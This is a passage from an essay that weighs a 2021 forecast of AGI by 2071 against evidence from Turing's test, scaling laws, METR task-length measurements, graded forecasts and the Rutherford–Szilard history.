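Alan Turing made a more modest fifty-year forecast in 1950. He expected that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after a five-minute typed conversation. No computer could do this well in 2000. In 2024, about a quarter of a century after Turing's date, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of such conversations, well above the 30% his forecast required.

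Simon's failed forecast is weaker evidence against the 2021 forecast than it looks. The fastest computer of 1965 did a few million calculations a second, hundreds of millions of times fewer than the 10^15 that Cotra estimates for a brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, so a forecaster in 2021 no longer had to assume that the hardware would appear, but still had to assume that somebody would find the right methods.

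### Scaling laws

By 2021 there was also a trend in how language models improved. Such a model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and researchers measure its errors with a number they call the *loss*. If the model gives the correct next piece a probability p, its loss on that piece is −ln p, so lower is better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss fell smoothly as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing power. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula:

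loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of pieces of text it learns from. For a model with 70 billion values and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the loss is about 1.94, which is equivalent to guessing among about seven equally likely options. Making both N and D ten times larger takes about a hundred times the computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81, or about six options.

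The formulas that researchers call *scaling laws* are trends fitted to data. Nobody has derived them from anything comparable to the physics that keeps the Sun stable, and later researchers have corrected the fitted numbers. A forecaster who trusts the formulas still can't use them to predict what a model will be able to do, such as whether a model with a loss of 1.81 can prove a theorem that a model with a loss of 1.94 can't.

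Developers have also found other ways to improve their models. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four causes of recent progress: training on more text, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for successful answers), giving a model more computing power while it answers, and software that lets it act as an agent. Sceptics in 2021 were right that larger models alone would not be enough, but progress continued because people kept finding methods that nobody had listed in advance, as they did with solar panels.

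### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, more directly measures what models can do. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, give the same tasks to a model several times, and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, and models usually finish much faster.

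Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure and found that the task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In November 2026 METR published new results with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

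| Model | Length of tasks it can do about half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 to 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about a working week |

If the length of tasks that models can complete had kept doubling every seven months after GPT-5, models would have been able to complete tasks that take a person a forty-hour week by late 2027 or early 2028. They reached that level at least a year earlier.

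This trend will stop, as Masrani would say, but we can't tell when from the data so far. METR explains that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would lead to wildly different estimates of where it levels off. A forecaster can instead try to predict when the trend will end from what is causing it. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributed the recent speed-up to rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, when that spending became a large share of the total, but progress hadn't slowed by November 2026.

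Fifty years would leave room for progress to slow a great deal. The length of tasks that models can complete has to double 11 times to get from forty hours to about 80,000 hours, a forty-year career for a person. At the present rate, that would take a little over three years. Even if the doubling time lengthened from under four months to four years, models would reach that length before 2071. However, the record covers only about seven years, and errors grow quickly when we extrapolate for longer than we have observed. The trend could also stop altogether.

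### How much the measure can show

The task length estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gives a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the estimated lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So we know the rate of improvement better than the level models have reached.

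A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how the difficulty of a task for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so it is much easier for a model to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

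Success half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks models could complete with 80% success were roughly five times shorter than those they could complete with 50% success. If the same curve continues, tasks at 99% success would be about 200 times shorter, so a model that completes forty-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% figures because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

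The most serious doubt about the forecast is whether METR's tasks resemble other work. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, which also makes them easy to train AI on. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of the task set had only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, and that many of these were of types AI companies were deliberately training for. METR expects the length of task that AI can complete to vary enormously between kinds of work.

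*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, includes tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but wasn't certain.

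Tests on real work show a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths implied by benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own research. Naam estimated from benchmarks that the best models in September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. For the companies' real work, the estimates were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, or 133 and 177 times shorter.

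The benchmark figure in this comparison was reconstructed from other scores, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Correcting for these problems would probably shrink the gap, but closing it would take a correction of more than a hundredfold. The evidence therefore suggests that AI is progressing rapidly on tasks with checkable answers but is much less capable on messy ones. AI that matched humans across the full range of cognitive tasks would have to do both kinds well.

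### Scoring recent forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared what people had predicted over the previous 18 months with what happened. Almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
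| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's task length at 80% success, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

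The researchers in the last row expected the milestone to take about thirty years, but it took less than two. Todd had given it only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Some forecasts about the economy were more accurate, with most people correctly expecting AI to have little effect on growth and employment by now.

Other scorers have found that some forecasts expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace they described. They later raised this to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public predictions. Four of the five it had settled by September 2026 were wrong,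 including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The people who make the loudest predictions tend to be the most optimistic, so this doesn't contradict Todd's finding about forecasters in general.

Todd's table is evidence against treating cautious AI forecasts as safe. But the forecasts in it cover the same short period and probably went wrong for the same reason, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Their errors also weaken part of the case for AGI by 2071. If a thousand researchers could be wrong by 28 years about mathematics, the surveys behind the 2021 forecast were weak evidence too, even if they turn out to have been too cautious.

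### What people expect now

According to Digg, Legg provisionally put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at 65% on 25 November 2026. In 2011 he wrote on his blog that human-level AGI was most likely to arrive in 2025 and gave 2028 as the mean of his estimates. Kanchwala reports that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. Legg and Erdil are forecasting different things, so the gap between 2028 and 2040 is partly due to definitions. But forecasters also disagree when they answer the same question. In a debate recorded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put it above 50%.

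These forecasters largely agree about 2071. Erdil's median implies at least an even chance of full automation by 2040, and if it hasn't happened by then, there are another 31 years in which it could.

The estimates have also been unstable. In July, Wiblin (2026) reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that many experts had moved their estimates later during 2025 and then earlier within months. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and praised them as "alien tools" two months later. People who change their minds this quickly can't know well when AGI will arrive, but they may still know enough to say that it will probably be before 2071. Wiblin considers the gap between clean tasks and messy ones one of the four biggest open questions about the timing.

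The critics of such forecasts have mostly kept to their position. In November 2024 Masrani and Chugg debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, and argued that a stated probability of AI catastrophe has no real meaning. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to imagine a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had worked on it. Deutsch said that this would change his mind about language models.

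Judging by the evidence as of December 2026, the forecast will probably come true. It could still fail if AI stays poor at messy work, if a war or a ban stops the research, or if people settle on a definition of AGI that includes every kind of physical labour. Forty-five years is a long time for any of these to last, but all are possible.

### Being right and being reasonable

Even if someone builds AGI next year, the forecast may still have been unreasonable in 2021. A person who bets everything on a double six and wins has still made a bad bet. Masrani claimed that nobody had grounds for the forecast, so we have to judge it by what people could have known at the time.

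They knew that human brains do what AGI is supposed to do, that the computation used to train AI was approaching one estimate of how much a brain does while growing up, and that language models improved smoothly with scale. They also knew that earlier forecasts had failed and that nobody could say which ideas were missing. This evidence justified taking AGI within fifty years seriously, and a careful person could have defended a probability anywhere from about 10% to 80%. It didn't justify saying flatly that we *will* have AGI by 2071. Cotra's own calculation left at least a 20% chance that we wouldn't. The forecast as Masrani worded it was overconfident, but "nonsensical" was the wrong word for the more careful claim that longtermists were making.

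If AGI arrives by 2071, a forecaster who said 60% will have assigned 12 times as much probability to that outcome as one who said 5%. This would be moderate evidence that the first forecaster had better judgement, though luck could also explain it. We can't make this comparison for someone who refused to give a number.

Confident denials can also be wrong. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had led the research that first split atoms, and he had good reason to doubt that they could supply power, because physicists split them by firing protons, and nearly all the protons missed because nuclei repel them. The few that hit released energy, but far less than it took to fire the rest.

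Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and was annoyed by it. Soon afterwards, he realised that neutrons might do what protons couldn't, because they have no electric charge and the nucleus doesn't repel them. If each split atom released two more neutrons, the reaction would sustain itself. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, in Rutherford's laboratory. The first nuclear reactor started up in Chicago in December 1942, a little over nine years after the speech.

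Rutherford was right about every method he knew of, but he wrongly generalized to all methods. People who were sure in 2021 that AGI could not arrive within fifty years made the same mistake, since they knew only that the systems of the time fell short. Masrani did not claim that AGI could not arrive in that time.

The novelist H. G. Wells had seemingly done better than Rutherford. In *The World Set Free* (1914), a scientist discovers how to release the energy of atoms in 1933, the year Szilard had his idea. Wells had good grounds for expecting atomic power at some point, because physicists had already measured how much energy radium gives off, but he had no grounds for choosing 1933.
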